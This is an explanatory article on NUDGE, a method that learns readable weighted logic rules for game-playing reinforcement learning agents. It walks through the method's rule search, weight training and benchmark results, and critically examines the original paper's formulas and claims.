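# Quentin Delfosse and NUDGE: learning readable rules for reinforcement learning agents

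## What problem was NUDGE meant to solve?

NUDGE (Neurally gUided Differentiable loGic policiEs) is a method for training game-playing agents that produces a short list of weighted logical rules a person can read. Quentin Delfosse, Hikaru Shindo, Devendra Singh Dhami and Kristian Kersting presented it at the 2023 machine learning conference NeurIPS, in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*. Agents that learn by trial and error usually store what they have learned in a neural network, where nobody can read it. A 2019 method had already replaced the network with logic, but only on toy problems, and its developers could not interpret everything it learned. NUDGE was an attempt to keep the logic, make it work in busier games and remove the meaningless parts.

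According to his TU Darmstadt page, Delfosse began his doctorate there in 2020, after degrees in engineering and computer science in Grenoble. He titled his research outline *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts*. A shortcut is a strategy that scores well in training for the wrong reason, such as tracking the opponent's paddle in Pong instead of the ball. Readable policies appeal to him partly because a person has some chance of spotting shortcuts in them. *GRAIL*, a 2026 paper he co-wrote with Shindo, Rößler and others, lists his affiliations as TU Darmstadt and Google Intrinsic, which makes software for industrial robots.

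### Learning from reward

Saulières describes reinforcement learning as a loop in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025). At each time step, the agent is in a state, which is the information it has about its surroundings. It takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a numerical reward. In GetOut, one of the games in the NUDGE experiments, a figure has to fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding a moving enemy. It can move left, move right, jump or stay idle.

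The agent learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones scaled down. The return is written Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Delfosse and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The policy is the function that turns the current state into a probability for each action. Training should change the policy so that the return goes up, but nobody tells the agent which action was correct. It only sees the rewards that followed, and those may depend on something it did fifty steps earlier. Actor-critic methods deal with this by training both an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of a state, V(s). This value is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps following its current policy. If Q(s,a) is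 the expected return after taking action a in state s, then Q(s,a) − V(s) measures how much better that action is than what the agent does on average. Training makes actions more likely when this difference is positive and less likely when it is negative.

Delfosse and his colleagues train their neural agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To keep a few lucky games from wrecking the policy, PPO's objective gives no further credit once an update has moved an action's probability more than a set fraction from its old value (20% in their settings).

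In deep reinforcement learning, the actor is a neural network that turns numbers describing the state into action probabilities through layers of learned weights. No single weight stands for "key" or "enemy nearby", so a person watching the agent jump cannot look up why it jumped. A common remedy is an importance map, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced a decision. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a map shows which inputs are important but not why. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, go further, arguing that a map can highlight every relevant object and so wrongly persuade a viewer that the agent understands the game. They see no way to expose the error except to alter the game and watch the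 agent play.

Importance maps are post-hoc explanations, made after training, and they leave the policy as opaque as before. The alternative is an intrinsic explanation, where the policy itself has a readable form, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly, 12 of them in the form of rules, and another 34 that train a readable imitation of an opaque policy. NUDGE falls somewhere between the two groups, because it uses a trained neural agent to guide the search for rules but then learns the rules' weights from reward rather than imitation.

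### Objects and rules

An agent that receives only pixels cannot directly use a rule about keys and doors. NUDGE therefore works on object-centric states, which describe a game frame as a list of objects, such as an agent, a key and a door, each with a type and a position. Object-detection software can produce such a list from an image, but in the NUDGE experiments both the NUDGE agents and the neural agents they were compared with received the descriptions ready-made. Object-centric input alone does not make a policy readable, since a neural network that receives coordinates instead of pixels is still hard to interpret.

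What NUDGE changes is the language of the policy, which is first-order logic. With the variables renamed X and Y, one of its rules for GetOut looks like this:

`right(agent) :- type(X,agent), type(Y,key), ¬has_key(X), on_right(Y,X).`

In English, the rule means "go right if the agent does not have the key and the key is to the agent's right." The sign `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and `¬` means "not".

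- `on_right`, `has_key`, `type` and `right` are predicates, the names of properties, relations or actions.
- `X` and `Y` are variables, placeholders for any objects in the game. The words `agent` and `key` are constants, which stand for one fixed thing.
- A predicate together with its arguments, such as `on_right(Y,X)`, is an atom. Put actual objects in place of the variables, as in `on_right(obj2,obj1)`, and the atom becomes a fact that can be true or false of a particular frame.
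- The atom to the left of `:-` is the head of the rule, and the atoms to the right are its body.

Delfosse and colleagues distinguish action atoms, which name an action, from state atoms, which describe the game. An action rule has an action atom as its head and state atoms in its body. The same action can have several rules, each giving a different reason to take it. A second rule for GetOut sends the agent right when it has the key and the door is to its right.

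The variables are what make the logic "first-order". Simpler propositional logic has no placeholders, so it would need a separate statement for each pair of objects, and a new batch of statements whenever the designer added a second key. (The `¬` is a small liberty, by the way. The formal definition in the paper allows only plain atoms in a body, and the appendix lists a separate predicate, `not_have_key`, for the negated case.)

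### The predecessor: Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning

Researchers had trained agents to use first-order rules since at least 2001, when relational reinforcement learning solved simple block-moving tasks. Those early systems searched for rules in discrete steps, so they could not use the gradient methods that later made neural networks successful. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019) introduced NLRL, a method that learns rules using gradients. NUDGE sets out to improve NLRL.

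NLRL builds on a rule learner called ∂ILP. Classical inductive logic programming looks for rules that fit a set of positive and negative examples. ∂ILP does this by giving every possible fact a confidence between 0 and 1 and every candidate rule a weight. Each step of deduction computes new confidences from old ones, with each rule contributing in proportion to its weight. The result varies smoothly with the weights, so ∂ILP can use gradients to adjust them. In NLRL, Jiang and Luo replaced the labelled examples with reward. An encoder turns the state into facts, several steps of deduction produce a confidence for each action atom, and a decoder turns those confidences into probabilities.

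Jiang and Luo report that the way the decoder turns confidences into action probabilities was crucial for getting readable policies. If the confidences of all the actions add up to 1 or more, the decoder divides each by the total. If they add up to less, it shares the missing amount equally among all the actions. For example, if four actions have confidences 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0, the missing 0.3 gives each action an extra 0.075, so the probabilities are 0.675, 0.175, 0.075 and 0.075. If the decoder always divided by the total, an agent could play well with tiny weights as long as the right action had the highest confidence. Under the equal split, low confidence means more random moves, so training pushes useful weights up towards 1, where a rule can be read as an ordinary logical statement.

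The candidate rules come from templates. A template fixes how many arguments a rule's head takes, how many extra variables its body may contain, and whether the body may use invented predicates, which have no meaning until the system learns rules that define them.

In one of the tasks, STACK, the agent starts with four blocks on the floor and must stack them in a single column. The designers supplied predicates only for whether one thing is on another, whether a block is the top of its column, and which entity is the floor. The learned rule for moving block X onto Y has a weight of 0.903 and the body `pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y)`. To understand it, the reader has to look up the rules for `pred3` and `pred4`, which depend on `pred1` and `pred2`. Jiang and Luo do this and arrive at a sensible policy, which is to take a free block from the floor and put it on a column at least two blocks high. But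 they concede that "no meaningful interpretation exists" for `pred1`.

Still, decoding the policy was worthwhile because it revealed that the policy gives no guidance when every block is on the floor, which is how the task begins. The agent then has to move at random. A score would not have revealed this gap, so the example is a good argument for readable policies in general.

### What the NUDGE authors found wanting

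Delfosse and colleagues accept that NLRL produces interpretable rules, but they complain about scale, invented predicates and the lack of explanations for single decisions.

Delfosse and his colleagues argue that NLRL scales poorly because the number of potential rules grows exponentially with the number of actions, entities and relations, so it uses a lot of memory. If the vocabulary allows m different atoms in a body, and a body may contain any combination of them, there are 2ᵐ possible bodies, which is about a thousand for ten atoms and a million for twenty. Jiang and Luo had worked on the memory problem and kept all their experiments under 10 gigabytes, but those experiments covered only a handful of blocks and a walk across a small grid. Delfosse and his colleagues dismiss such settings as simple, purpose-built environments. This is a little unfair, since they adapted GetOut and two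 other games for their own experiments, but their games do have moving enemies and continuous positions.

Every rule in the STACK and cliff-walking policies that Jiang and Luo print in their main text has exactly two atoms in its body. Short bodies keep the number of candidate rules down, but a condition with four parts, like the GetOut rule above, then has to be built from invented predicates. The complaint about these predicates is that they have no stated meaning, which makes a policy hard to read once the game is complicated. NUDGE allows longer bodies, discards most of the candidates with the help of a neural agent, and uses only predicates that a person has named beforehand.

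Jiang and Luo considered it a strength that their agent needed so little background knowledge and formed its auxiliary concepts itself. The drawback of NUDGE's approach is that a human has to supply both. In 2026, Shindo and colleagues, including two others who had worked on NUDGE, wrote that both methods depend on relations that people specify by hand. NUDGE depends on them more heavily because it cannot add any of its own.

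The remaining complaint is that NLRL does not show how much each input mattered to an agent's decision. This is true of the published method, but it does not seem to be a limit of the design. NUDGE calculates each input's importance from gradients, and NLRL is also differentiable, so the same calculation ought to be possible there. Jiang and Luo did not attempt it.

### Interpretable and explainable

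That last complaint rests on the distinction between "interpretable" and "explainable" that gave the NUDGE paper its title. Delfosse and colleagues call a policy interpretable if a person can read it as a set of weighted rules. They call an agent explainable if it can show which inputs were important for a particular decision, and they expect the explanation to change with the state. In GetOut, the policy is interpretable because a person can read its rules, and the agent is explainable if it can show that it went right just now because it lacked the key and the key lay to its right. The distinction is useful because a reader could understand every rule in a long list and still not know which of them determined a given move.

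This distinction between interpretability and explainability is not standard. Jiang and Luo describe their policies as explainable and cite a definition of interpretability that already includes the ability to explain a decision. The NUDGE paper is itself inconsistent. Its introduction first defines interpretability as the capacity to articulate the thinking behind an action, which sounds much more like what it later calls explainability. A year later, Kohler and colleagues, including Delfosse, treated interpretability as "intrinsic explainability" and named the lack of definitions as the field's biggest challenge. Saulières also finds no agreed way to classify work in the field. The discussion below uses the NUDGE paper's distinction.

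Delfosse and colleagues compare NUDGE with competing methods in a table, and two of its four columns are based on those meanings. Besides NLRL, the table includes NeSyRL and DiffSES. NeSyRL, a 2021 method by Daiki Kimura and colleagues, learns the parameters of soft logical operators, whereas NUDGE learns weights for whole rules. DiffSES, by Wenqing Zheng and colleagues, searches for symbolic expressions over objects.

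| Method | First-order logic | Neural guidance in the search | Interpretable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLRL | yes | no | yes | no |
| NeSyRL | yes | no | yes | no |
| DiffSES | no | yes | yes | no |
| NUDGE | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Delfosse and his co-authors chose the table's four criteria, all of which are features of NUDGE, so NUDGE was certain to meet every one. They limited the comparison to the most relevant methods that share at least two of these features, but they left out PIRL, a 2018 method that learns readable programs with neural guidance and seems to qualify by their own description. A column for "forms its own concepts" would have had a yes for NLRL and a no for NUDGE. The table does support their narrower claim that NUDGE was the first method to use neural guidance for differentiable first-order policies and to address both interpretability and explainability.

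## How does NUDGE find rules and choose actions?

Before NUDGE can search for rules or train their weights, a person has to describe the game in logical terms.

### What a person must supply

Delfosse and colleagues designed the search so that experts would not have to write the candidate rules by hand. The experts still have plenty to do. For each new game, someone must provide:

- the predicates, for both the state of the game and the actions
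- a valuation function for each state predicate, which gives its atoms a degree of truth between 0 and 1
- initial rules, from which the search starts
- mode declarations, which limit the atoms that may enter a rule.

According to the README of the published *NUDGE* code, the user also writes code to extract objects from the game and to map action predicates to the game's real actions. Each valuation function is a short Python function with the same name as its predicate. For example, the `closeby` function looks up the positions of two objects and turns the distance between them into a degree of truth.

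*BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, from the submarine game Seaquest. An S-shaped curve, sigmoid((x − a)/b), can turn an oxygen level x between 0 and 100 into a value for "the oxygen is empty". With a = 20 and b = −5 (numbers chosen here for illustration), an oxygen level of 10 gives 0.88 and a level of 40 gives 0.02. Whoever picks a and b therefore decides how low the oxygen must be to count as empty. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) prints a 16-rule NUDGE policy for Seaquest that includes the rule `up_air(X) :- oxygen_low(B)`, where most of the knowledge is in the hand-written predicate `oxygen_low`.

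The functions don't always carry over from one game to another. In the GRAIL paper, Shindo and colleagues show that "left of" has to mean something different in each of three Atari games. In Seaquest, horizontal position is enough. In Kangaroo, the player must also be on the same platform as the ladder, and in Skiing, position is measured relative to the midpoint between two flags. GRAIL learns such functions instead of requiring a person to supply them.

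The initial rules contain hints too. For jumping in GetOut, the search starts from this:

`jump(agent) :- type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy).`

This rule already connects jumping with enemies, so the search only has to discover that the enemy should be close.

Mode declarations come from classical inductive logic programming. Each one names a predicate that may appear in a rule's body, how often it may appear, and what it may apply to. GetOut has six:

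| Predicate | Uses allowed per rule | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | 2 | an object, which may be new to the rule, and its type |
| `closeby`, `on_left`, `on_right` | 1 each | two objects that are already in the rule |
| `have_key`, `not_have_key` | 1 each | one object that is already in the rule |

In the paper's notation, the entry for `closeby` is `modeb(1, closeby(+object, +object))`. A plus marks an input variable, which must already occur in the rule. A minus, which `type` has on its object, marks an output variable, which may be new. The declarations for the game Loot also use `#` for a constant, such as a particular color. Only `type` can introduce a new object, and it may appear only twice, so a GetOut rule can relate the agent to only one other object. A rule for going right to the key therefore can't include an exception for when an enemy is in the way. Instead, the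 rule for fetching the key and the rule for jumping compete to determine the action.

These limits make the search space small. When we extend the jump rule above, we can leave out each of the five remaining predicates or use it in one of two ways, such as `closeby(O1,O2)` or `closeby(O2,O1)`. That gives 3⁵ = 243 possible bodies, if we ignore the variable in the rule's head, and a computer could score all of them. In GetOut, the human restrictions therefore probably do more than the neural guidance to keep the search manageable, although the guidance still helps to pick out the good rules.

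BlendRL, a successor to NUDGE, uses a language model for much of this work. GPT-4o writes the predicates, rules and Python functions from a description of the task, with a NUDGE rule set as an example.

### Choosing an action

Delfosse and colleagues write the policy as three functions applied in turn:

```
π(s) = f_act( f_reason( f_perceive(s) ) )
```

Perception turns the list of objects into a valuation vector, which has one number between 0 and 1 for every possible fact. The valuation functions supply the numbers for state atoms, while action atoms start at 0. In the paper's small example, `type(obj1,agent)` has the value 0.8, `type(obj2,enemy)` has 0.6, `closeby(obj1,obj2)` has 0.3 and `jump(agent)` has 0.

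Reasoning works out how strongly the rules support each action atom. Take the finished version of the jump rule:

`jump(agent) :- type(O1,agent), type(O2,enemy), closeby(O1,O2).`

The program first replaces the rule's variables with actual objects in every possible way. Each result is called a grounding. With two objects there are two groundings, one where obj1 is the agent and obj2 the enemy, and one where they swap roles. The number of groundings grows quickly with the number of objects, which is one reason NUDGE uses a lot of memory.

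For each grounding, the program multiplies the values of the atoms in the body. Multiplication works as "and" because one value near 0 brings the whole product near 0. The first grounding gives 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144. The second needs obj2 to be the agent and obj1 to be the enemy. The example has no values for those facts, but if they are 0, so is the product. Multiplication also puts long rules at a disadvantage, because a body with four atoms, each with a value of 0.9, gets only 0.66.

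The rule should apply if any of its groundings holds, so the program joins them with a soft version of "or":

```
softor(x₁, …, xₙ) = γ log( exp(x₁/γ) + … + exp(xₙ/γ) )
```

Here γ is a smoothing parameter, not the discount factor. When γ is small, the result is almost exactly the largest of the inputs, so 0.144 and 0 give 0.144. With γ = 1, they would give 0.77, which would be useless as a degree of truth. The paper's list of settings doesn't include this γ, but Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto (2021) used 0.00001 in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples*, from which NUDGE takes much of its machinery. NUDGE uses softor instead of an ordinary maximum because softor's output changes smoothly with every input, which gradient-based training needs.

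NUDGE then assigns weights to the candidate rules. If there are C candidates and the designer wants a policy of M rules, NUDGE keeps M separate lists, each with one number per candidate. A softmax exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its list. This gives positive weights that add up to 1, so each list represents a soft choice of one rule. In the paper's illustration from GetOut, M is 5 and C is 10.

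With a single list, the rule weights would have to add up to 1, so two useful rules could never both have weights close to 1. Separate lists avoid this, which is why the weights in a printed NUDGE policy can add up to more than 1. They also need fewer weights than ∂ILP, the rule learner behind NLRL, which gives a weight to every pair of rules. In a task about learning addition, Shindo and colleagues needed 120 weights, while the pairwise scheme needed 1,600.

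To calculate a list's support for an action atom, NUDGE multiplies the value of each rule for that atom by the rule's weight in the list, then adds the results. In the trained GetOut policy, the jump rule has a weight of 0.574 in one list. Using that weight in the small example gives a support of 0.574 × 0.144, or about 0.083. NUDGE then combines the support from the M lists with another softor, and the result stays at about 0.083 if the other lists give the jump rule less weight.

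The program can repeat this reasoning for several rounds, feeding the results back into the valuation vector. One round is enough for the GetOut rules because their bodies contain only state atoms that no rule changes. More rounds would matter if some rules produced facts that other rules needed.

Finally, NUDGE turns the action atoms into probabilities. An action may have several atoms, such as `right(1)` for going to the key and `right(2)` for going to the door, and softor combines them into one score for "right". A softmax over all the action scores then gives the probabilities. If jump scores 0.083 and the other three actions score 0, the agent jumps with probability 27% and takes each of the others with probability just over 24%.

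That is close to random, and the formula can't favor one action much more strongly even with perfect evidence. If one of four actions scores 1 and the rest score 0, its probability is only 48%. But the paper's overview diagram gives "right" a probability of 0.95 when its strongest atom has a value of 0.89 and the jump atom has 0.32. The printed formula would give about 0.42. Either the numbers in the diagram are only illustrative, or the program sharpens the scores in a way the paper doesn't describe.

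### Finding the rules

NUDGE's search, which its developers call neurally guided symbolic abstraction, is a beam search. It builds rules one atom at a time and keeps only the most promising at each stage. It goes as follows for each action:

1. Start with the initial rules, which are very general.
2. Make new versions of each rule by adding one state atom that the mode declarations allow.
3. Score every new rule by how well it agrees with the neural agent.
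4. Keep the k best and go back to step 2 with those.
5. After a set number of rounds, return the rules collected along the way as the candidates.

Adding an atom makes a rule more specific, because the rule then has one more condition to meet. In the paper's main text, the program picks the new atom at random, while in the appendix's formula, it generates a new rule for every permitted atom. As printed, the algorithm never adds the rules selected in the last round to the collection, so three rounds can lengthen a rule by only two atoms.

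The 2021 method of Shindo and colleagues searches for rules in nearly the same way, but it scores each rule by counting how many labelled positive examples follow from it. Games have no such labels, because nobody has marked the right action for each frame, so NUDGE uses a trained neural agent instead. The agent has to play well before the search begins, or it would guide the search badly.

To score a rule R, the program imagines a policy that has R as its only rule, with a weight of 1. It compares that policy's action probabilities with the neural agent's over a set of recorded states:

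```
eval(R) = (1 / N(R)) · Σₛ π_neural(s) · π_R(s)
N(R)    = Σ_τ Σₛ Πⱼ vₛ[j]
```

In the first line, the program multiplies the two policies' probabilities for each action and adds up the products over the actions and the states s. The sum is large when both policies favor the same actions. In the second line, τ runs over the groundings of the rule, and the product is the value of the grounded body in state s. N(R) therefore measures how often and how fully the rule's conditions hold. Delfosse and colleagues divide by N(R) because very general rules would otherwise score too well.

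In an invented example with two states and two actions, "jump" and "other", the neural agent jumps with a probability of 0.9 in the first state, where an enemy is close, and 0.1 in the second, where it is far away. The body of the rule "jump if an enemy exists" has the value 1 in both states, so the softmax of 1 and 0 gives a jump probability of 0.73 in each. Agreement is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.68 in the first state and 0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.32 in the second. Dividing the total of 1.00 by N, which is 2, gives a score of 0.50. The table compares this rule with three more specific ones.

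| Condition for jumping | Value of the body in the two states | Total agreement | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy exists | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| An enemy is close | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| An enemy is far away | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Something that almost never holds | 0.01 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 50 |

Adding `closeby` more than doubles the score, as it should, but most of the gain comes from halving N rather than from better agreement. Even the backwards rule of jumping when the enemy is far away scores higher than the general rule. This may do little harm, because the search mainly compares rules with the same number of added atoms, and among those "close" scores higher than "far away".

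The last row is a bigger problem. When a rule's conditions almost never hold, the printed formula divides by a number close to 0 and gives the rule an enormous score. GetOut's mode declarations would allow a rule that requires the agent to have the key and not to have it. None of the published policies contains such a rule. The code may have a safeguard that the formula lacks, or training may have given these rules so little weight that they disappeared, so the program may not have this problem.

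A warning from Delfosse and colleagues also suggests that the program differs from the printed formula. They say that if the neural agent never took a certain action, all the rules for that action would get the same score and the search would be random. Under the printed formula, the scores would still differ because N differs. The warning would make sense if the program scored each action's rules only on states where the neural agent took that action.

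The developers acknowledge that NUDGE needs a sufficiently expressive set of predicates to approximate a neural policy. For example, if a good player relies on the enemy's speed and no predicate describes speed, the search cannot find the right rule.

The search is also optional in practice. The *NUDGE* README lists beam search under "TODO", as a separate script that can run with or without scoring. The ordinary training command starts from a set of rules already in a folder, and users may edit those rules or write their own.

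### Training the weights

The candidate rules start with random weights, and NUDGE then learns better ones by playing the game. The logic policy is the actor. The critic is still a neural network, and it may come ready-trained from the neural agent. After each move, training applies these updates:

```
δ = r + γ·v(s′) − v(s)
φ ← φ + δ · ∇φ v(s)
W ← W + δ · ∇W ln π(s)
```

Here r is the reward, s is the old state, s′ is the new state, v is the critic's estimate, and γ is the discount factor. The number δ is positive if the move turned out better than the critic's estimate. The second line adjusts the critic's parameters φ, and the third adjusts the rule weights W.

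Suppose the critic values a state at 5. The agent jumps over an enemy, receives no immediate reward, and lands in a state that the critic values at 6. With γ = 0.99, δ is 0 + 5.94 − 5 = 0.94, so training makes jumping more likely in that situation. Training can change only the rules' weights, and it gives more weight only to jump rules whose conditions held at the time.

These equations are simplified. They omit the learning rates, and Delfosse and colleagues also say they trained the agents within the PPO framework. To make the agent explore, they had it choose some moves at random, nearly all of them at first, about 37% after 500 games and eventually 2%.

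Training concentrates each list's weight on a few rules. In the GetOut illustration, the weights start spread over ten candidates, and four or five (the paper gives both numbers) redundant rules end up with very little weight. NUDGE can then prune the low-weight rules to make the policy easier to read. The printed GetOut policy has five rules: one for jumping, and left and right versions of going to the key and going to the door. Their weights range from 0.291 to 0.574, all well below 1, so pruning may slightly change how the agent plays.

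A reader can see that the jump rule has a weight of 0.574 but not why the critic's estimates led to that value. BlendRL also uses a neural critic, because a critic approximates a number, the expected return. After training, the agent doesn't need the critic to choose its moves.

### Replacing a network is not explaining it

Delfosse and colleagues describe NUDGE as distilling a neural policy into logic rules. These rules don't show how the neural agent reaches its decisions, because the search compares them with the agent's action probabilities and never examines the network's internal workings.

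Two policies can choose the same actions for different reasons. The Pong agents described earlier, for example, follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. As long as the paddle and the ball move together, a rule based on the ball could match such an agent's actions almost perfectly. Someone who used that rule to explain the network would wrongly conclude that it relies on the ball, and would miss the shortcut.

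Training then moves the rules further from the neural network, because it adjusts their weights to earn more reward rather than to imitate the network. The finished policy may therefore act differently. NUDGE produces a new agent that replaces the network, and the rules describe how this new agent chooses its moves. They don't explain the original network.

If the network relies on a shortcut that the predicates can express, the search will tend to favor rules that contain the same shortcut, so the new agent can inherit it. A reader might then spot the shortcut in the list of rules.

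## How well does NUDGE play, and does it cope with changed games?

Delfosse and colleagues tested NUDGE on two Atari games and three games they built by modifying Procgen, a benchmark with automatically generated levels. They added the three games because they saw Atari as a test of reflexes rather than logic.

- GetOut is the game from the earlier examples, with a key, a door and an enemy.
- In 3Fishes, the agent is a fish that must eat a smaller fish and dodge a bigger one.
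- In Loot, the agent collects one or two keys and opens the chests of the same color.
- In Asterix, an Atari game, the player moves between horizontal lanes, collecting some objects and avoiding others.
- In Freeway, also on Atari, a chicken has to cross a busy road.

### Scores on the original games

The table gives average scores, with standard deviations where the paper has them.

| Game | Random play | Comparison agent | NUDGE |
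|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 235 ± 134 | DQN: 124.5 | 6,259 ± 1,150 |
| Freeway | 0.0 ± 0 | DQN: 25.8 | 21.4 ± 0.8 |
| GetOut | −22.5 ± 0.41 | Unweighted rules: 11.59 ± 4.29 | 17.86 ± 2.86 |
| 3Fishes | −0.73 ± 0.05 | Unweighted rules: −0.24 ± 0.29 | 0.05 ± 0.27 |
| Loot | 0.57 ± 0.39 | Unweighted rules: 0.51 ± 0.74 | 5.66 ± 0.59 |

On Asterix, NUDGE scored about 50 times as much as DQN (Deep Q-Network), an early deep reinforcement learning method. But this DQN agent did worse than random play, so beating it is weak evidence that NUDGE plays well. Delfosse and colleagues describe NUDGE's Freeway score as similar to DQN's, though it was 17% lower. They took both DQN scores from a 2016 paper by Hado van Hasselt and others. They say that all their agents received descriptions of objects, but the DQN agents can't have, because DQN learns from pixels.

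An expert supplied the rules for both Atari games. The results therefore show that NUDGE can learn useful weights for good rules, but they don't test its ability to find the rules.

In the other three games, the comparison agents used NUDGE's rules with every weight set to 1. On Loot, they did no better than random play, so the learned weights clearly matter there. On GetOut and 3Fishes, NUDGE's average is higher, but its range overlaps the comparison agent's. The paper's claim that NUDGE "clearly outperforms" these agents in every game is therefore too strong.

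Delfosse and colleagues compare NUDGE with neural PPO agents by plotting returns during training instead of listing final scores. They report that NUDGE did better on 3Fishes, was more stable on GetOut and converged faster on Loot. In the abstract they describe NUDGE as "outperforming purely neural" agents, but only the 3Fishes result is a claim about better scores. Their weaker claim in the list of contributions and the conclusion, that NUDGE can compete with these agents, fits the evidence better.

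The Loot result also depends on whether we count the steps used to train the PPO agent that guides NUDGE's search. Every agent trained for 800,000 steps on each game, except PPO on Loot, which needed 5 million. If the PPO agent guiding NUDGE also took 5 million steps, NUDGE needed 5.8 million in total.

The same plots contain the paper's only direct test of neural guidance. The unguided agents, labeled "Neural Logic RL", accepted every rule they generated. They did worse than both NUDGE and PPO in all three games, though they had at least as many rules as the smallest guided agents (5 versus 5 in GetOut, 30 versus 6 in 3Fishes and 40 versus 8 in Loot).

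This is decent evidence for the guided search, with two reservations. The unguided agents used NUDGE's actor-critic training, so they did not fully reproduce NLRL. Five rules are also a tiny fraction of those that GetOut's mode declarations allow, so the result could depend on which five the program generated. The paper doesn't explain how it arrived at them.

### Changing the game after training

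Delfosse and colleagues then changed the three games and tested the agents without any retraining.

| Changed game | Random play | Neural PPO | NUDGE | NUDGE on the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetOut+: a larger world with five enemies | −22.5 ± 0.41 | −20.88 ± 0.57 | 3.60 ± 2.93 | 17.86 |
| Loot-C: chests of different colors | 0.56 ± 0.29 | 0.83 ± 0.49 | 5.63 ± 0.33 | 5.66 |
| 3Fishes-C: color decides which fish to eat | −0.64 ± 0.17 | −0.37 ± 0.10 | 3.26 ± 0.20 | 0.05 |

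(The conference version prints 3.6 for NUDGE on 3Fishes-C, probably by mistake.)

GetOut+ and Loot-C test whether NUDGE can transfer to changed games without anyone editing its rules. NUDGE lost most of its score on GetOut+, but PPO played almost as badly as a random agent. First-order rules have an advantage here because the variable in the jump rule can stand for any of the five enemies.

NUDGE's score hardly changed on Loot-C, where the colors are different, probably because none of the eight rules in the printed Loot policy refers to color. They send the agent towards a nearby key, or towards a nearby door if it has the key for it. This robustness is useful, and PPO evidently lacked it, but it shows little about how NUDGE would cope with a change to something its rules do refer to.

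3Fishes-C is that kind of change. All the fish are the same size, and the agent may eat green fish but must dodge red ones. A person who knew this replaced the atom `is_bigger` with `same_color` in NUDGE's rules. Nobody gave PPO equivalent information, so its failure isn't evidence that it generalizes worse. The test shows that a person can repair a readable policy in seconds, which is impossible with a neural network.

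The repair may have taken more than replacing "is bigger than" with "same color". Unlike "same color", "is bigger than" depends on the order of the two fish. With a literal swap, the printed rule for dodging a bigger fish would make the green agent dodge green fish, which it is supposed to eat. Either the editing went further than the paper describes, or the agent in this test had different rules from the printed ones.

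Oddly, the score rose from 0.05 to 3.26. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a small red fish is easier to dodge than a big one. If so, 3Fishes-C is partly an easier game, and the score combines the effects of the repair and the smaller fish.

They also made a harder version of Loot, Loot-hard, in which the agent has to open everything and then reach an exit. They trained agents on the new game, so this wasn't a transfer test. NUDGE scored 9.2 ± 2.0 and PPO 8.4 ± 3.2. With spreads that wide, the result looks more like a draw than the "dominance" they describe for NUDGE.

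### Later results on Atari

NUDGE's developers co-wrote all the later papers discussed here, most of which introduce a method meant to improve on NUDGE. In the BlendRL paper, Shindo and colleagues compare several agents on three Atari games. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey while monkeys attack her. In Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers, shoots enemies and surfaces for oxygen. In Donkey Kong, the player climbs towards a captive princess and jumps over barrels.

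The scores below are human-normalized, which means that 0 is the score of random play and 100 is the score of a human player.

| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | Donkey Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 98.4 | 61.3 | 3.5 |
| Neural PPO | 26.1 | 14.8 | 28.4 |
| NLRL | 111.2 | −3.3 | 0.4 |
| NUDGE | 112.1 | −3.6 | 1.7 |
| BlendRL | 474.4 | 94.7 | 48.4 |

NUDGE beat the human score on Kangaroo, did worse than random play on Seaquest and made almost no progress on Donkey Kong. But the paper's appendix lists settings for Kangaroo that turn off the falling coconuts and repeat the first level. If NUDGE's scores come from that version, the human score isn't directly comparable.

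BlendRL does better by combining two policies. A neural policy looks at the pixels, and a logic policy like NUDGE's looks at the objects. The agent mixes their action probabilities:

```
π(s) = β · π_neural(pixels) + (1 − β) · π_logic(objects)
```

The weight on the neural policy, β, is between 0 and 1 and changes from moment to moment. In Kangaroo, weighted rules raise β when a monkey or coconut is close and lower it when nothing is around. Suppose β is 0.9 because a monkey is near, and the neural policy gives punching a probability of 0.8 while the logic policy gives it 0.1. The agent then punches with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. When the monkey is gone, the agent mostly follows the logic policy and heads for the ladder. Both policies and the blending rules train together, and an extra term in the training objective discourages the agent from relying on only one policy.

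Shindo and colleagues argue that quick, precise reactions are very hard to write as rules, and BlendRL's scores support this. But nobody can read the neural part, which controls the agent at the most dangerous moments.

NUDGE and NLRL have almost the same raw score on Kangaroo, 3,058 and 3,034. Neural guidance is the main thing NUDGE adds to NLRL, but these scores probably don't show whether it helps, because NUDGE may have had no guidance in this experiment. The main text says NUDGE searched for rules with the help of a PPO agent, while the appendix says the NUDGE agents used the same rule set as BlendRL, which GPT-4o had written.

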